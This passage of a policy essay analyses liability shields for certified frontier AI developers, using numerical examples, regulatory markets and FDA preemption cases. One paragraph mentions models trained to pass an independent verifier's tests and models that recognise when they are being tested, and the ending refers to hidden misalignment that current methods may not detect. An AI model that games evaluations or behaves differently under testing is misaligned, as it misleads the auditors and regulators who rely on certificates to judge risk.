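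Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed a related system called regulatory markets. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to reach that outcome, and the government would revoke the licences of those that failed. Hadfield has praised Connecticut's voluntary pilot, but regulatory markets don't need a liability shield to attract developers, because participation is compulsory.

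Recent events also weaken the argument that shields are needed for uptake. OpenAI supported the final version of SB 813, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports, although the bill no longer contained a shield. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted compulsory audits in Illinois. Supporting a bill is easier than passing an audit, and smaller companies may need more persuasion. But the largest developers, whose certificates matter most for catastrophic risk, don't seem to need immunity to agree to outside checks.

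### What a certificate tells outsiders under each rule

The earlier example of 100 developers shows how a liability shield affects a certificate's credibility. Fifty developers have safe models with a 1% chance of failure, and fifty have unsafe models with a 10% chance. Ten of the developers with unsafe models sincerely think their models are safe. A failure causes $50 billion in harm, and certifying a model earns $2 billion.

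Suppose an IVO must now examine each model before the developer can certify it. The IVO passes every safe model and one in five unsafe models. Without a shield, victims win half of their cases. With a strong presumption of reasonable care, they win a quarter, and with immunity they win none.

| Rule | Unsafe models submitted | Unsafe models certified | Average chance of failure among certified models |
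|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Strong presumption | 50 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Full immunity | 50 | 10 | 2.5% |

Without a shield, the 40 developers that know their models are unsafe don't apply, because each would expect to pay $2.5 billion in damages to earn $2 billion. The only unsafe models submitted come from the ten developers that wrongly believe their models are safe, and the IVO catches eight of them. Under the presumption, a developer that knows its model is unsafe expects to pay only $1.25 billion in damages, less than the $2 billion it would earn, so it applies. Immunity makes applying even more attractive.

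The IVO still helps when nobody can sue. If all 100 developers certified their models without any check, the average chance of failure would be 5.5%. The IVO alone reduces this to 2.5%, as liability alone did in the earlier example. Outsiders can trust a certificate most when both apply.

A shield also makes the certificate's credibility depend much more on the IVO. If a lenient IVO passed four unsafe models in five, the average under full immunity would be 5%, hardly better than with no check. Without a shield it would be about 2.2%, because most developers with dangerous models would still not seek certification.

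Weaker shields may not make the certificate less credible. In this example, developers that know their models are unsafe don't apply for the certificate as long as victims win more than 40% of cases. If an evidence rule like Connecticut's reduced victims' chances from 50% to 45%, the certificate would be as informative as before. A damage cap above $40 billion would not change who applied, but a lower one would lead all the developers with unsafe models to apply.

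Shields also affect what a developer does after it is certified. Suppose its engineers then discover that the model is unsafe, and that a repair would make it safe and prevent $4.5 billion of expected harm. The repair would save the developer $2.25 billion in expected damages with no shield and about $1.1 billion under the presumption. With full immunity it would save nothing, unless the developer expected to lose its certificate.

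Weil's main objection is that a shield gives a developer a reason to do only what earns the shield, whereas liability gives it a reason to reduce risk in any way that costs less than the damages it avoids. In the example, a developer with an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing the IVO's examination, so it would pay up to $1.6 billion to be sure of passing. It could spend that money on making the model safer or on training it to do well in the IVO's tests. The second option is a realistic danger because some models can already recognise when someone is testing them.

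Making the shield easy to lose, as with Connecticut's original rule against misleading an IVO, would restore some of the developer's stake. Suppose a developer had full immunity but would lose it, and certainly have to pay all the damages, if victims proved that it had lied to the IVO. A developer that needed to lie to pass would then not seek verification if it thought victims had more than a 40% chance of exposing the lie. Victims would be likely to expose it only if they had access to the developer's internal test results, and the rule would not affect developers that sincerely believed what they told the IVO.

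This assumes that victims would have a good chance of winning without a shield. Under present law they often wouldn't, especially when an agent harms a stranger. If victims won only 20% of cases, every developer in the example would apply with or without immunity. Outsiders might then benefit from giving up such weak liability in return for a strict, independent examination. But they could end up worse off if courts or legislators later strengthened liability and certified developers kept their immunity. A shield that expired after a few years would reduce this risk.

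### When should compliance end liability?

In two 1984 papers, Shavell considered how regulation and liability work together. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might do or when victims might never manage to sue it, while liability works better when the company knows more about its own risks than the regulator does. All of these conditions apply to frontier AI, which suggests using both.

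In Shavell's analysis, companies should usually remain liable even after complying with regulations, because the regulator has to write one rule for companies whose risks it can't tell apart. Suppose a $20 million precaution would prevent $5 million of expected harm at each of nine developers and $60 million at a tenth, which runs more dangerous agents. Requiring it of all ten would cost $200 million and prevent only $105 million of harm, so the regulator is right not to require it.

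The tenth developer knows about its own agents, so it will take the precaution voluntarily if it expects to pay for the harm it causes, but not if complying with the regulator's rule makes it immune from liability. Shavell also wouldn't automatically hold a company liable for breaking a rule, since the rule may demand too much of a company whose risk is unusually low.

Compliance could safely end liability if the regulator had examined the particular product so thoroughly that a jury would be unlikely to make a better decision. American law has tried this with medical devices. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The Supreme Court held that the statute blocked his main claims, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the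 catheter its most demanding form of approval and a jury's verdict would count as a state requirement.

The Court had reached a different result in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), which concerned a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared only because it was similar to older devices. The agency spent about 1,200 hours on average on an application for full approval and about 20 on a clearance. Patients can also sue a manufacturer for breaking the FDA's rules, even if the device had full approval.

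Even a demanding approval system can leave people without compensation for a dangerous product. In 2007 Medtronic withdrew its Sprint Fidelis leads, wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart, because they could fracture. The FDA had approved them as a modification of an earlier product, without new clinical trials. Relying on *Riegel*, a federal judge nevertheless dismissed many patients' claims in 2009. AI developers update their models far more often than Medtronic did its leads, so a liability shield that carried over from one version to the next could soon protect a model that nobody had examined closely.

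Congress has not given makers of brand-name drugs comparable protection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a patient's award against a drugmaker even though the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. The Court noted that lawsuits can uncover hazards the agency doesn't know about and encourage companies to disclose them. That argument applies even more strongly to frontier AI, where developers hold most of the evidence and regulators have far less experience.

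The AI certification schemes in California and Connecticut are voluntary, and neither lets the state keep a model off the market for failing an IVO's tests. This means that no AI certificate now available in either state resembles full approval of a medical device.

A narrow shield might still make sense where experts can measure a harm well. Suppose an IVO tests a medical transcription tool on a large sample of real recordings and finds that it gets fewer than one in 100,000 drug doses wrong. If the developer gave the IVO accurate information, kept monitoring the tool and had the IVO test each new version, a court could reasonably treat the certificate as decisive in a suit over a wrong dose. The court shouldn't treat it as decisive if the tool broke into the hospital's network, because the IVO never tested for that. A certificate covering hidden misalignment would have to rest on methods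 that METR, with deep access to Anthropic, did not trust to detect a higher risk.
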